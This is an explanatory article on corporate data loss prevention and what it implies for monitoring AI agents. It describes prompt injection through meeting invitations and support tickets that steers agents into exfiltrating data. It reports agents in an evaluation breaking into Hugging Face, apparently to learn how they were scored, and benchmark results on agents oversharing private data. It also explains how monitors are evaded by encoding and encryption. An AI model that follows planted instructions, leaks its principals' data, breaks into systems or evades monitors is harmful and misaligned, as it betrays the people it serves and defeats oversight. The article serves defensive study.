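# What two decades of corporate data loss prevention teach about monitoring AI agents for data leaks

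## What data loss prevention is, and how AI agents leak data

Data loss prevention (DLP) software uses rules to detect or block confidential data leaving an organisation. Companies have bought it since the early 2000s to keep customer records, medical files and source code from leaving by email, by USB drive or over the web. Exfiltration is the security term for moving data out of an organisation's control without permission, whether by accident or on purpose. AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task by taking actions through tools, now read many of the same files as employees and can send data out by many of the same routes. Companies have started to use their existing software to monitor agents, but most evidence of how well it works comes from monitoring people.

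### How DLP works

*Understanding and Selecting a Data Loss Prevention (DLP/CMF/CMP) Solution*, by the security analyst Rich (2007), defines DLP products as those that apply central policies to data at rest, in motion and in use by analysing its content. Data at rest is data in storage. DLP software might scan a company's file servers for credit card numbers, and if it finds a document containing them on a server where they don't belong, it can encrypt the document, remove it or warn its owner. Data in motion is data crossing a network, where the software searches emails, instant messages and web traffic for content such as fragments of source code. Data in use is data that somebody is handling at a computer, for example by copying a document to a USB drive, pasting a passage elsewhere or encrypting a file to evade the other checks.

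DLP differs from a rule such as "no attachments to outside addresses" because it analyses the data itself, which is called content inspection. Rich's example was a PDF inside a Word file inside a zip archive, with one paragraph that matches a protected document. A rule about senders and recipients cannot find that paragraph.

DLP software runs in three places: the user's computer, the network gateway, and the cloud. On the computer, it can watch the USB port and the clipboard, which network equipment can't observe. At the gateway, where company traffic meets the internet, it can check everyone's email and web uploads at once. In the cloud, products called cloud access security brokers cover files that may never touch the company's network, such as those an employee uploads from a home laptop to an online storage service. Gartner's *Magic Quadrant for Cloud Access Security* ranked DLP among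 the controls that these brokers' customers deployed most often.

The company chooses what happens after a match. It can log the event and let the data through, warn the user, block the action, or quarantine the message or file, which means holding it until someone has reviewed it. For example, when someone tries to paste credit card numbers into ChatGPT, Microsoft's DLP policies for Windows computers can either block the paste or show a warning that the user can override.

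Any of these responses can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is an alert on legitimate activity, such as the payroll clerk's monthly email to the firm's accountant. A false negative is a leak that raises no alert. Companies hear about blocked payroll emails within the hour, but they may never learn of a missed leak.

### Tools that watch the person

An insider-threat tool records what authorised users do and flags behaviour that suggests theft or sabotage. The US National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) lists the minimum monitoring for computers that hold national security information: keystroke logging, screen capture, the full content of emails and chats, file shadowing (tracking a document even after someone renames or moves it) and alerts that analysts can set for particular actions. The agency's insider-threat programme then combines this data with records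 from elsewhere in the agency, including disciplinary files, performance reviews, payroll garnishments, foreign travel and polygraph reports.

The same guide lists DLP as one possible feed among several, which fairly describes how the two relate. An engineer who copies three thousand drawings in the week before resigning may break no DLP policy with any single copy, because the engineer is authorized to open every drawing. The volume and the resignation look suspicious together, and only a tool that follows the person over time can connect them. But when a loyal employee with a clean record attaches the wrong spreadsheet, only content inspection has a chance of catching the mistake.

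### From network boxes to agents

Vontu, one of the first DLP companies, dates from 2001, according to the IT History Society. Its Protect v3, announced in January 2004, searched outgoing email and attachments, web mail, web posts and file transfers, according to Help Net Security's *Vontu Announces Industry's First Data Firewall to Battle Insider Information Leakage* (2004). That May, a reviewer for Network Computing's *Vontu Protect Monitors Data Departures* (2004) plugged the product into a switch port that monitored the lab's network traffic. A machine connected this way receives copies of the traffic, so it can report a leak but can't stop it. Version 4.0 added a component that could stop outgoing emails, according to Thomasnet's *Vontu Introduces the Industry's First Solution to Monitor and Stop Data*. By January 2007, a single Vontu product covered stored data, network traffic and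 users' computers, including USB drives.

Large security firms then bought DLP companies. ABC News' *Symantec Buys Vontu* noted that state laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches had made leaks more expensive. In November 2007, Symantec agreed to pay $350 million for Vontu, which had $30 million in revenue. 451 Research's *DLP deal flow* lists other deals from that autumn, including Raytheon's purchase of Oakley Networks for $193 million and Trend Micro's purchase of Provilla for an estimated $15 million. By 2009, buyers were paying one to two times a DLP firm's yearly sales, down from about ten times.

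After WikiLeaks published classified US military and diplomatic documents in 2010, President Obama signed an executive order in October 2011 on protecting classified networks. The White House said every agency using these networks would have to run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats. In November 2012, *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (Obama, 2012) required agencies to monitor employees' use of classified networks, analyse threat information centrally, and protect the civil liberties and privacy of all personnel.

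Commercial products also moved towards monitoring behaviour. Gartner, the market research firm, named "user behavior analytics" as a category in 2014 and widened it a year later to include entities other than users, according to Warner's *User Behavior Analytics (UBA/UEBA)* (2019). These products were meant to learn what is normal for each account and flag departures from it. Gartner's *Market Guide for UEBA* (2018) described the category as already sliding into the "Trough of Disillusionment", the firm's name for the period when early buyers' hopes fade. Cloud access security brokers, another category Gartner named, date from 2012.

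DLP products for agents are about a year old. Microsoft extended its DLP and insider-risk tools to agents in November 2025. In August 2026 Anthropic launched inference hooks, a feature that first sends the input for its Claude models to the customer's own DLP server. Claude waits until the server returns "allow" or "deny". Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* that the feature works with DLP systems from established vendors such as Netskope and Zscaler, so a company can apply rules that it wrote for employees. Bedrock Data's Agent DLP, in the version released in November 2026, checks more than single messages. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Bedrock Data launches Agent DLP to police AI agents*, it follows an agent's use of sensitive data through a whole task, infers what the user wanted, and masks data or blocks the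 action when the behaviour falls outside policy.

### One task, step by step

A language model can only produce text, and a program around it turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a calendar. When the model writes a request to a tool, the program runs the tool and returns the result to the model. A tool call is one such request, together with its inputs and result. Anthropic illustrates inference hooks with the example of an employee who wants tomorrow's schedule, and data can leak at every step of that process.

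1. The employee types "Find my calendar for tomorrow". This prompt travels to a model on Anthropic's servers, so anything confidential that the employee pastes in has already left the company's own machines.
2. The model issues a tool call to check the calendar. Its inputs go to whoever runs the tool. Here that is Microsoft's office service, which holds the calendar anyway. An unfamiliar tool would receive whatever the model chose to put in the request.
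3. The tool returns the meetings. Titles, guest lists and notes may now sit in the text the model is working from, although the employee only wanted times. Nothing has leaked yet, but any of it can surface in a later step.
4. The model replies with the schedule. That is harmless if the reply goes to the calendar's owner, and less so if it lands in a chat that forty people read.

Suppose the employee then says, "Send it to the client I'm seeing at ten." The agent makes another tool call, this time to email, and pastes in the whole day's schedule, including a two o'clock meeting whose title names a takeover target. This is exfiltration, even though there was no attacker and the agent did roughly what its user asked.

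An attacker can also get in at step 3, because outsiders can send meeting invitations containing text addressed to the agent. Planting text in material an agent reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection. Stevens (2026), in *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do*, describes it arriving through support tickets, documents and database query results, and advises companies to design their systems for the case where the model follows the planted instructions.

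Existing products cover different parts of this sequence. In the version described in Anthropic's *Inference hooks*, the customer's server checks the prompt, the tool call and the tool result but not the final reply. For agents under Microsoft's Agent 365 service, the audit log records exchanges between agents and tools, but DLP can block or audit only what passes between agents and humans in Teams, shared files and email. That would include an email to the client, but only if the DLP policy covers agents. A policy that covers only users and groups will "silently exclude" agents, according to Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific data protection controls*. Their activity then never appears in the DLP reports, so an administrator who assumed an older policy covered them would see no sign of a leak.

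### Three kinds of leaker, twice over

DLP and insider-threat tools grew up around three human sources of leaks. Each has a rough counterpart among agents. (An agent's principals are the people and the organisation it works for.)

| Human source | Agent source | Who wants the data out |
|---|---|---|
| Careless employee | Mistaken agent | Nobody |
| Outsider with a stolen account or malware | Hijacked agent, acting for an outsider, usually after a prompt injection | The outsider |
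| Thief with authorised access | Agent acting against its principals' wishes | The thief, or the agent |

Employees and agents are most alike when they leak data through carelessness. A coding assistant that exposes passwords while doing its assigned work is one example. Neither the employee nor the agent is hiding anything, so the data tends to go out in readable form. Rich, an analyst, judged DLP "highly effective" against mistakes and bad business processes, but gave no measured catch rate. An employee who gets a warning can stop and think, but according to Microsoft's documentation, its agents are unaware that DLP has blocked them. The agent's owner has to follow the alerts and work out how the block affected the rest of the job. Agents also write a lot of new text, and what an Agent 365 agent writes doesn't inherit the sensitivity labels of its source files, so its summary of a document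 marked confidential starts out unmarked.

A hijacked agent is like a stolen account in that an outsider decides what data leaves, but almost nothing that helps a company defend against a stolen account helps here. A thief with a stolen password has to sign in, perhaps from an unusual place or at an unusual hour, and the company can cancel the password. A prompt injection works through the agent's own credentials, and the agent may go on with the user's task while it serves the attacker. Replacing those credentials doesn't remove the poisoned ticket, which the next agent will read. An employee fooled by a phone scammer is probably a better comparison, except that the same planted text may work on every agent that reads it.

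The remaining case is an agent that acts against its principals' wishes. The comparison with a dishonest employee is most tempting here, but it is also least tested. Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, points out that both can use legitimate credentials and improvise. Schuett was responding to the break-in of July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in its August 2026 investigation that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation scored them. Because they broke into another company's systems, the case is better evidence of what agents will do unasked than of whether DLP would catch an agent taking its own employer's data out.

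Microsoft has administrators add an AI agent to an insider-risk policy "as you would a user". But many of the signals that make such a policy work on people, such as debts, a resignation letter or a history of conflict with a supervisor, don't exist for an agent. An agent's operator can, however, keep a record of every tool call it makes, which is a fuller record of work than most employers have of anyone. Rich warned in 2007 that DLP was "at least a few years away" from stopping a knowledgeable attacker. That warning applies to both employees and agents, since a model whose training data included DLP manuals is arguably knowledgeable.

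### How good the evidence is

Most published figures on DLP come from the companies that sell it, and even work that looks independent often has ties to a vendor. Websense, which had recently bought a DLP company, sponsored Rich's SANS-reviewed guide, *Understanding and Selecting a DLP Solution* (2007), although Rich states that he developed the content independently. Radicati Group's *Data Loss Prevention* (2025) bases its ranking partly on vendor interviews, and Broadcom, which now owns Symantec's DLP line, distributes a copy. The findings may still be true, but few people had a reason to publish the fact that a product had failed badly. Vendors have published many surveys of security managers, but these record what managers remember and believe, and there are few independent tests. The evidence for agents is no better so far. The Agent Security Index listed 102 security tools by 20 November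 2026 and checks each listing against the vendor's own site, which can confirm what a product is meant to do but can't show how many leaks it stops.

A deeper problem would remain even if every vendor were scrupulous. The figure a buyer wants is the detection rate:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{leaks caught}}{\text{leaks caught} + \text{leaks missed}}$$

Nobody counts the leaks that monitoring software misses, so its detection rate is unknown. Suppose a company confirms 40 leaks that its software caught in a year. The software's detection rate is 80 per cent if it missed another 10 leaks and 10 per cent if it missed another 360, but the company's records would look the same in either case. Court files and official inquiries sometimes describe thefts that monitoring missed, but only those discovered some other way, and thefts by skilled thieves may never be discovered.

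Detection rates are easier to measure for AI agents. A researcher can plant a secret, run an agent on the same task a thousand times and know exactly how many leaks there were to catch, which an employer can't do with employees. The measured rate applies only to the kinds of leak the researcher thought to stage.

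## How monitoring tools recognise confidential content

DLP software has to recognise confidential text before it can block anything. Vendors designed most of its methods for employees who attach, forward or paste existing files. An agent often writes new text, so a method that works on employees' email may miss the same facts in an agent's summary.

### Patterns and checksums

The crudest method is to search for a keyword, such as the code name of a secret project. Another is to search for a pattern, such as the sixteen digits of a card number, with or without a space after every fourth. Order numbers and parcel codes can also have sixteen digits, so DLP software usually adds the Luhn test, a checksum that issuers build into card numbers.

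The test doubles every second digit, counting from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds up all sixteen values, and the number passes if the total is a multiple of ten. For example, 4111 1111 1111 1111, a dummy number that programmers use to test payment pages, passes. Its eight doubled digits add up to 22 (one 8 and seven 2s) and the other eight add up to 8, for a total of 30.

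For any first fifteen digits, exactly one final digit makes the checksum a multiple of ten, so a random 16-digit number passes one time in ten. A file of 10,000 random 16-digit identifiers yields about 1,000 apparent card numbers. The software can discard most of them by checking whether the opening digits belong to a card company. The dummy card number passes that check too, and it appears in plenty of harmless documentation.

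A count threshold makes the software ignore a file until it contains a set number of matches. Cisco's *Best Practices for the Data Loss Protection Policy* gives a default of one match and uses ten as an example of a higher threshold. If an email lists 20 random order numbers, the chance that at least one passes the Luhn test is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88 per cent, while the chance that ten or more pass is about seven in a million. A threshold of ten prevents almost all of these false positives, but it also lets through an email with nine real customers' card numbers. It hardly helps with a spreadsheet of 200 order numbers, because about 20 of them will pass by chance.

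Cisco also recommends raising an alert only when certain words appear within ten terms of the match, such as "Canada" and "bank" for a Canadian bank account number. This prevents false alerts on a list of parcel codes, but it also misses a real account number sent under the heading "acct".

A master's thesis by Fathollahi Kalkhoran (2021), *A Systematic Process to Improve Data Loss Prevention in a Large Organization*, shows this trade-off at a company of about 5,550 people. Microsoft's scanner searched 540,335 files on one server and flagged 1,943. Fathollahi Kalkhoran checked 240 of the flagged files by hand and estimated that 680 flags were right and 1,263 wrong. Requiring more than one match and at least 85 per cent confidence cut the wrong flags to 364. But even a slightly looser filter, with an 80 per cent confidence threshold, kept only 170 of the 680 correct flags. About two-thirds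 of the remaining flags were therefore still wrong, much the same share as before. The thesis presents this as a success because it divides the 364 by all 1,943 original flags. In an earlier scan of three folders, similar filters had looked much better, cutting wrong flags from 19 to 1 and correct ones from 8 to 4.

The thesis also estimated how many sensitive files the scanner missed, which few companies do. In 310 files checked by hand, 15 contained sensitive material that the scanner had missed, including job applicants' CVs and a list of salaries. At that rate, the scanner would have missed about 26,000 files across the whole server and detected under 3 per cent of the sensitive ones. The sample is too small and too unevenly chosen to support these estimates, and some of the missed files were passport scans, which the tool couldn't read. But changing the thresholds would not have helped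 the scanner find the CVs, because a CV has no checksum.

### Matching registered data

Exact data matching replaces the general shape of a card number with a list of the company's actual card numbers. The company exports a table of customer records and runs each value through a hash function, which turns text into a number and always gives the same number for the same text. The DLP software then hashes the words and numbers in outgoing messages and looks them up in the table. If the table holds 100,000 cards, the expected number of chance matches among 10,000 random 16-digit identifiers is

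$$\frac{10^4 \times 10^5}{10^{16}} = 10^{-7}$$

compared with 1,000 for the Luhn test alone. Names are harder, since a rule that looked for surnames would stop half the company's mail. Administrators usually require two values from the same row, such as a surname and an account number. The method cannot recognise a customer who signed up after the last export, or anything that was never in a table.

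For documents, the equivalent is fingerprinting. A hash of the whole file finds only perfect copies, so the software hashes many short overlapping pieces. Storing every hash would take more space than the documents themselves. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003), in *Winnowing*, worked out which ones to keep:

1. Strip out spaces, punctuation and capitals.
2. Hash every run of $k$ consecutive characters.
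3. Slide a window across the list of hashes, $w$ at a time, and keep the smallest hash in each window (the rightmost one if there is a tie).

Their example starts from "A do run run run, a do run run", which yields 17 runs of five characters. With windows of four hashes, the method keeps only five fingerprints. Any shared passage of at least $w+k-1$ characters will produce a match, where $w$ is the number of hashes in a window and $k$ is the number of characters in a run. A passage that long contains a full window of hashes, so both documents contain the same window and therefore the same smallest hash. In the example, any shared passage of at least eight characters will produce a match.

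An earlier method kept only the hashes divisible by a fixed number as fingerprints. It did not guarantee that a long passage would have one, and in tests on web data it left stretches longer than an average page with no fingerprint. MOSS, a service that detects copied programming assignments, also used winnowing. Its developers reported no apparent false positives and traced every reported miss to a bug or a user's mistake. That is a good record, but misses that teachers never noticed would not have been reported.

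Suppose a company sets $k$ to 20 and $w$ to 31, which guarantees a match on any shared passage of 50 characters. It registers a memo containing the sentence "The board approved the purchase of Harlow Foods for $40 million." An agent writes, "Directors have agreed to buy Harlow Foods for forty million dollars." The longest run the two sentences share, "harlowfoodsfor", has only 14 characters, so no hash matches (barring a rare collision), although the agent has given away everything in the sentence. To be sure of catching it, the company would have to lower $k$ to 14 and keep every hash ($w = 1$), and the software would then also flag any invoice containing the words "Harlow Foods for". Copied program code is a little easier to catch, because the software can replace every variable name with the same letter before hashing. Renaming the variables therefore doesn't hide a copy, though rewriting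 the function does.

### Labels and the Copilot failure

A sensitivity label is a tag such as "Confidential" that a person or a program attaches to a file. A DLP rule can act on the tag without examining the text, so checking it takes little computing and doesn't depend on how the text is worded. But labels only work if somebody has applied them. In one sample at Fathollahi Kalkhoran's company, the software detected sensitive data in 5,436 files, of which employees had labelled 42. In other samples there, employees had labelled 27 per cent of files before a compulsory training course and 40 per cent three days after it. Software can apply labels automatically, but it does so by matching patterns, so it makes the same mistakes as other pattern matching.

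Companies also rely mainly on labels to keep files away from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. According to Microsoft's documentation, an administrator can write a DLP rule that stops Copilot from using the contents of items with a chosen label, though Copilot may still list those items as citations.

In early 2026 this rule failed for two email folders, Sent Items and Drafts. Customers reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes the advisory, which blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in those folders despite their confidential labels. By 10 February Microsoft was rolling out a fix. Press reports that Copilot had summarised confidential emails against customers' DLP rules were correct. Microsoft's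 advisory, as quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, called the messages "incorrectly processed".

The fault may not have leaked anything. In Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization*, Microsoft said that users had written the emails themselves, and that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". If so, Copilot was showing people summaries of their own mail, which isn't exfiltration. Microsoft also said its "data protection policies remained intact", which is harder to accept, since the policy was to keep those emails out of Copilot. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* noted that Microsoft hadn't disclosed how many customers the fault affected.

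The labels in this case were correct, but the software failed to apply them in two folders, and customers had to find this out for themselves. Office365ITPros sent a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot found the message and declined to disclose its contents, but the fix had already arrived by then. A customer who ran the same check on every folder each week would probably have caught the fault sooner.

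Microsoft's documentation lists other gaps. The rule doesn't cover calendar invitations, so it wouldn't protect a meeting title that names a takeover target. It also doesn't cover emails sent before 2025, and DLP cannot scan a file that a user uploads directly into a prompt. Microsoft is closing some gaps. Its *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity-labeled files* describes extending the rule from the company's cloud storage to files stored anywhere, including on a laptop. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft also plans a control that would keep sensitive files out of its Cowork assistant's answers even when they carry no label, and that release is expected in January 2027. That control relies on software having already classified the files as sensitive.

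### Classifiers and language models

To train a classifier, the company supplies a few hundred contracts and a few hundred harmless documents, and the software learns which features separate them. It then gives each new document a score, and the company chooses the score that triggers an alert. A language model can do the same job without examples. It receives the document and a written description of what counts as confidential, then classifies the document as confidential or not.

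*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) compares several of these approaches. Dobrovolskyi fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B, an open-weight model, on 78,358 labelled samples. The other models received only a prompt, and one approach used a set of 48 patterns without a model. The main test used 1,000 synthetic documents in seven categories, such as medical, financial and safe. A smaller test used 500 documents from public sources, including Enron emails and medical transcriptions.

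| System | Right category, synthetic documents | Safe synthetic documents wrongly flagged | Right category, public documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterns | 52.7% | 12.8% | not reported |
| Fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B | 95.0% | 2.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79.9% | 22.4% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.9% | 33.2% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5 | 76.9% | 48.8% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.4% | 63.2% | 82.0% |

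The patterns found 84 per cent of the documents with passwords or access keys, but none of the medical or confidential ones. The zero is weaker evidence against pattern matching than it seems, because the patterns Dobrovolskyi describes cover things like card numbers and key formats. A keyword rule for "TOP SECRET" would presumably have caught some of the missed documents.

The fine-tuned model's lead is also probably overstated, because Dobrovolskyi built both the model and the test. About half the training samples were synthetic, as was the main test. When two reviewers relabelled 200 of the documents without seeing the original answers, the model scored 90.8 per cent on the 195 they could settle. However, the test required the model to choose the right category, which is a stricter standard than DLP needs. The model put only 68 of 100 medical documents in the medical category, but it labelled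 the other 32 as personal or confidential data, so a DLP system would have stopped them all.

The prompted models' false positives are the more worrying result. Many of the safe documents were tutorials and templates designed to look dangerous, so the rates on ordinary office mail should be lower. But a model that flags between a fifth and two-thirds of such documents would produce more alerts than reviewers could handle. All four commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

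Language models outperformed Google's DLP tool at finding passwords in real email. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, tested whether criminals could use language models to search stolen email for valuable secrets, which is the same task as DLP. They searched half a million emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Google's tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70 per cent of what it flagged was right. A language model found over 600, with over 95 per cent right. Running the DLP tool on the whole collection cost $1.50, while the cheapest language models cost $60 to $100, a small fraction of a cent per email.

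Two narrower tests support the same conclusion, with reservations. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) used 3,000 strings that patterns had picked out as possible passwords or keys, half of them real. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.985 on F1, a measure that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of secrets found. Patterns alone would have flagged all 3,000 and been right half the time. Since patterns chose the candidates, the test can't show how many secrets the patterns missed. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025), a study of comments left in the source files of scientific papers, looked at secrets that patterns miss, such as a password given in an ordinary sentence. On 300 synthetic comments, many models found at least one sensitive item but overlooked others in the same comment. Those models are good enough to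 flag a file for review, but not to black out the secrets and let the rest through.

Speed matters too when an agent makes hundreds of tool calls. In Dobrovolskyi's test, the patterns took 0.2 milliseconds per document, the fine-tuned model about four seconds, and the commercial models between six and 24 seconds. A company could run the patterns on everything and use the language model only on messages that leave the organisation.

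### The same record, two recipients

Even a perfect classifier would establish only what the data is, not whether a particular disclosure is proper. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of a patient who may expect a physician, but not a bank's loan officer, to see the same medical record. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a disclosure is proper when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. Applying the theory, as *PrivacyFlow* (2026) summarises it, requires knowing the sender, the recipient, the person the data is about, the type of information, and the conditions on which it was shared.

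Conventional DLP rules cover some of this crudely, for example by allowing payroll data to go only to the accountant's address. That is manageable when the payroll clerk sends one such email a month, but an agent may deal with a courier, a customer and a software supplier within one task. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that a customer's postal address belongs in a delivery request but not in a product-support request, and that permission to read the address doesn't determine which request the agent may include it in.

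*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents get this right unaided. The researchers gave 12 agents 936 office tasks each, in simulated versions of services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In one task, a human resources employee asks for a candidate update for the hiring manager. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra found the candidate's background check and included it in the update. The share of tasks with at least one leak ranged from 32.5 per cent, for Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code framework, to 94.4 per cent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework. The same Claude model leaked in 43.6 per cent of tasks in a different framework, OpenClaw. When the researchers ran each task five times, the share with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points.

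These rates don't reflect everyday use, because the researchers reworded the tasks to tempt agents into oversharing and kept only those on which another agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked. They also marked the agents against privacy rules the agents hadn't been shown, and an employee who had never seen the company's policy might also do poorly.

Instructions may reduce leakage considerably. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) found that 12 of 15 agents leaked in more than half of their test scenarios, but that countermeasures which needed no retraining cut leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points and also made the agents more useful. *Loyal Agents* (2026) cites two less encouraging results from 2024. GPT-4 disclosed private information inappropriately 39 per cent of the time in the ConfAIde benchmark, and PrivacyLens found substantial leakage even when the prompt asked for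 privacy.

The agents tested by Guo and colleagues best protected the kinds of data that patterns recognise most easily, which is the study's most useful result for a company choosing DLP methods. On average, the agents disclosed 17.1 per cent of the credit card details and 29.4 per cent of the social security numbers they should have protected, but 76.5 per cent of booking details and 84.7 per cent of personal preferences. No checksum exists for a candidate's preference for working from home, so adding card-number rules to such an agent would not stop most of its leaks.

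### When the agent writes the message

Pattern matching and exact matching are still worth running on agents. An agent whose task involves an account number normally has to reproduce the digits correctly, even if it rewrites the sentence around them, so both methods can detect the number unless someone has encoded it to hide it. Fingerprints still work when an agent attaches a file, uploads a folder or quotes a long passage, all of which agents do, but they are close to useless against summaries.

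The remaining case is an agent describing the takeover of Harlow Foods in its own words. Of the methods that inspect content, only a classifier or a language model has much chance of recognising this, and a language model can also take the recipient into account. A tool call to send an email contains both the text and the address, so the model can be given both. It must also be given the company's policy on who may know what, which many companies have not written down in enough detail.

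Labels could avoid the problem of wording if they followed the information into new text. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) reports that, since July 2026, files generated by Microsoft 365 Copilot have inherited the highest label on any of the data it used. Kusenberg, a consultant, had Copilot turn a highly confidential conversation about a fictional acquisition into a Word report, which was labelled "Highly Confidential" without any assessment of its content. The drawback is that a harmless lunch order drawn from the same conversation would presumably get the same label. Label inheritance also doesn't extend to Agent 365 agents.

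## Encoding, reformatting and encryption

Software that inspects content can only check what it can read, and it is easy to change a file's form without losing information. Ordinary programs and thieves both do this every day by reformatting, encoding or encrypting data. Reformatting moves the content into another kind of file, such as a PDF. Encoding rewrites the data by a public rule that anyone can reverse. For example, base64, which email programs use for attachments, turns "secret" into "c2VjcmV0". Encryption scrambles the data so that only someone with the key can unscramble it.

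### A test of three products

In 2015, researchers from ETH Zurich and two other Swiss organisations published an independent test of three DLP products from major vendors. They installed each product on a workstation and tried to send data out over the web. They kept the vendors anonymous and called the products A, B and C. Trade magazines had given some of the products high ratings.

The researchers gave every product the same three rules. One blocked any document containing an email address, using the vendor's own pattern. The other two each blocked a made-up keyword. The first keyword, VH2uJKLi, has only letters and digits, which a browser sends unchanged. The second, c/M!=&zu, has punctuation that a browser replaces with codes when it submits a form (a slash becomes %2F), so the product had to decode the text before it could find a match. The researchers put matching text into a plain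 text file, a Word document, an Excel spreadsheet and a PDF, and also compressed the text file as zip, gzip and 7z archives.

They considered three sources of leaks:

- **Ordinary browsing.** An employee uploads or pastes something confidential, by accident or on purpose, without disguising it.
- **An insider with a browser.** A frustrated employee wants to steal data but can't run any other program that reaches the internet. The employee can still disguise a file, because a web page can run a script that re-encodes the file before uploading it.
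- **Malware with full control.** It can run any program on the computer and can switch off the DLP software.

The researchers imitated them with a script that ran inside the browser and a separate program that uploaded files by itself, as malware would.

| What left the computer | Product A | Product B | Product C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text pasted into a web form | Blocked | Missed | Blocked |
| Pasted text, then base64-encoded | Blocked | Missed | Blocked |
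| File, ordinary upload | Blocked, except 7z | Blocked, with a gap | Blocked |
| File, sent by the browser as raw data | Missed | Blocked, with a gap | Partly blocked |
| File, base64-encoded in the browser | Missed | Blocked, with a gap | Missed |
| File, sent by the separate program | Blocked, except 7z | Missed | Blocked |
| File, base64-encoded by the separate program | Missed | Missed | Missed |
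| File, sent as malformed web traffic | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Product B failed to enforce the rule for the second keyword in Word and Excel files, and product A failed to stop 7z archives. Otherwise, all three products stopped ordinary file uploads. That is a decent result for a company worried about careless staff, but B let through everything the researchers pasted, and pasting the wrong paragraph into a web form is a fairly common accident.

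None of the products withstood the insider or the malware. An insider could get past A or C just by re-encoding a file in the browser. Getting past B took no technical skill, because the insider could open the document and paste its text into a form. One vendor claimed that its product dealt with insiders and malware, which the researchers found to be false. Only one of the three vendors acknowledged the limitation.

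### Checking before or after the change

Product A blocked base64-encoded text but missed base64-encoded files under the same rules. The study's most useful finding is that the control point, the place where a monitor can see or stop data, explains this difference.

The researchers couldn't see inside the products, so they inferred what each one monitored from when its alerts appeared. An alert while their tool was opening a file meant that the product monitored file reads, and one that appeared only when the data was being sent meant that it monitored network traffic. They concluded that A and C monitored the clipboard and the computer's network traffic, while B monitored only the files that certain programs, including the browser, opened.

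A checked pasted text on the clipboard, while it was still readable, so nothing the script did to it afterwards made a difference. An uploaded file never passed through the clipboard, so A first checked it in the network traffic, after the script had encoded it, and found no match. B checked the same file as the browser opened it, before the encoding, and blocked it.

The researchers therefore recommended monitoring both file reads and the clipboard to stop an insider who has only a browser. None of the three products did both. Checking network traffic is enough for ordinary browsing, because browsers encode data in standard ways that data loss prevention software can decode.

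Base64 is also standard, and A and C could have decoded it as easily as any recipient. A vendor could fix that in an update. The order of the steps would still matter if every product decoded base64 perfectly, because a script can use an encoding that the vendor has never seen, or encrypt the file, and no update lets a filter read an encrypted file without the key.

A check on file reads also finds nothing if another program has encrypted the document before the browser opens it. Malware with full control of the computer can disable every check that runs there. It can't disable a check at the company's network gateway, but it can encrypt the data before it gets there. The researchers concluded that no combination of the control points they had identified would stop such malware. They still thought the gateway was worth having because its records of who connected to what help investigators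 afterwards.

The study is eleven years old and covers three products and one channel, so it can't show how today's products would score. Some evidence suggests the basic limit remains. According to a June 2024 article in SecurityBrief UK, network DLP can decrypt a web connection but can't analyse a file that is itself encrypted. The article reads like a vendor's case against rival products, so I give this point weight only because it follows from what encryption is.

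### Linwei Ding's notes

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, got confidential files past the company's DLP system without encrypting them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding copied material about Google's AI supercomputers into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. He uploaded more than 1,000 files this way from May 2022 to May 2023.

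Google had a DLP system that "monitored and logged certain data transfers". According to the indictment, Ding's method "helped DING evade immediate detection". The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of his arrest, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, alleged more specifically that the method evaded the DLP system. Prosecutors repeated the point when the trial opened, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

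Google discovered Ding's uploads in two stages. On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account from China, and Google had detected this by 8 December. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he didn't mention the earlier uploads. He resigned on 26 December. Around 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It then searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the first of which was 19 months old.

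The records of those uploads had existed all along, so Google lacked only a reason to look at them. The indictment doesn't suggest that the conversion to PDF gave it one. It also doesn't describe how Ding prepared the files he uploaded in December, and he was uploading from China this time, so we can't conclude that Google caught that upload because he hadn't disguised it.

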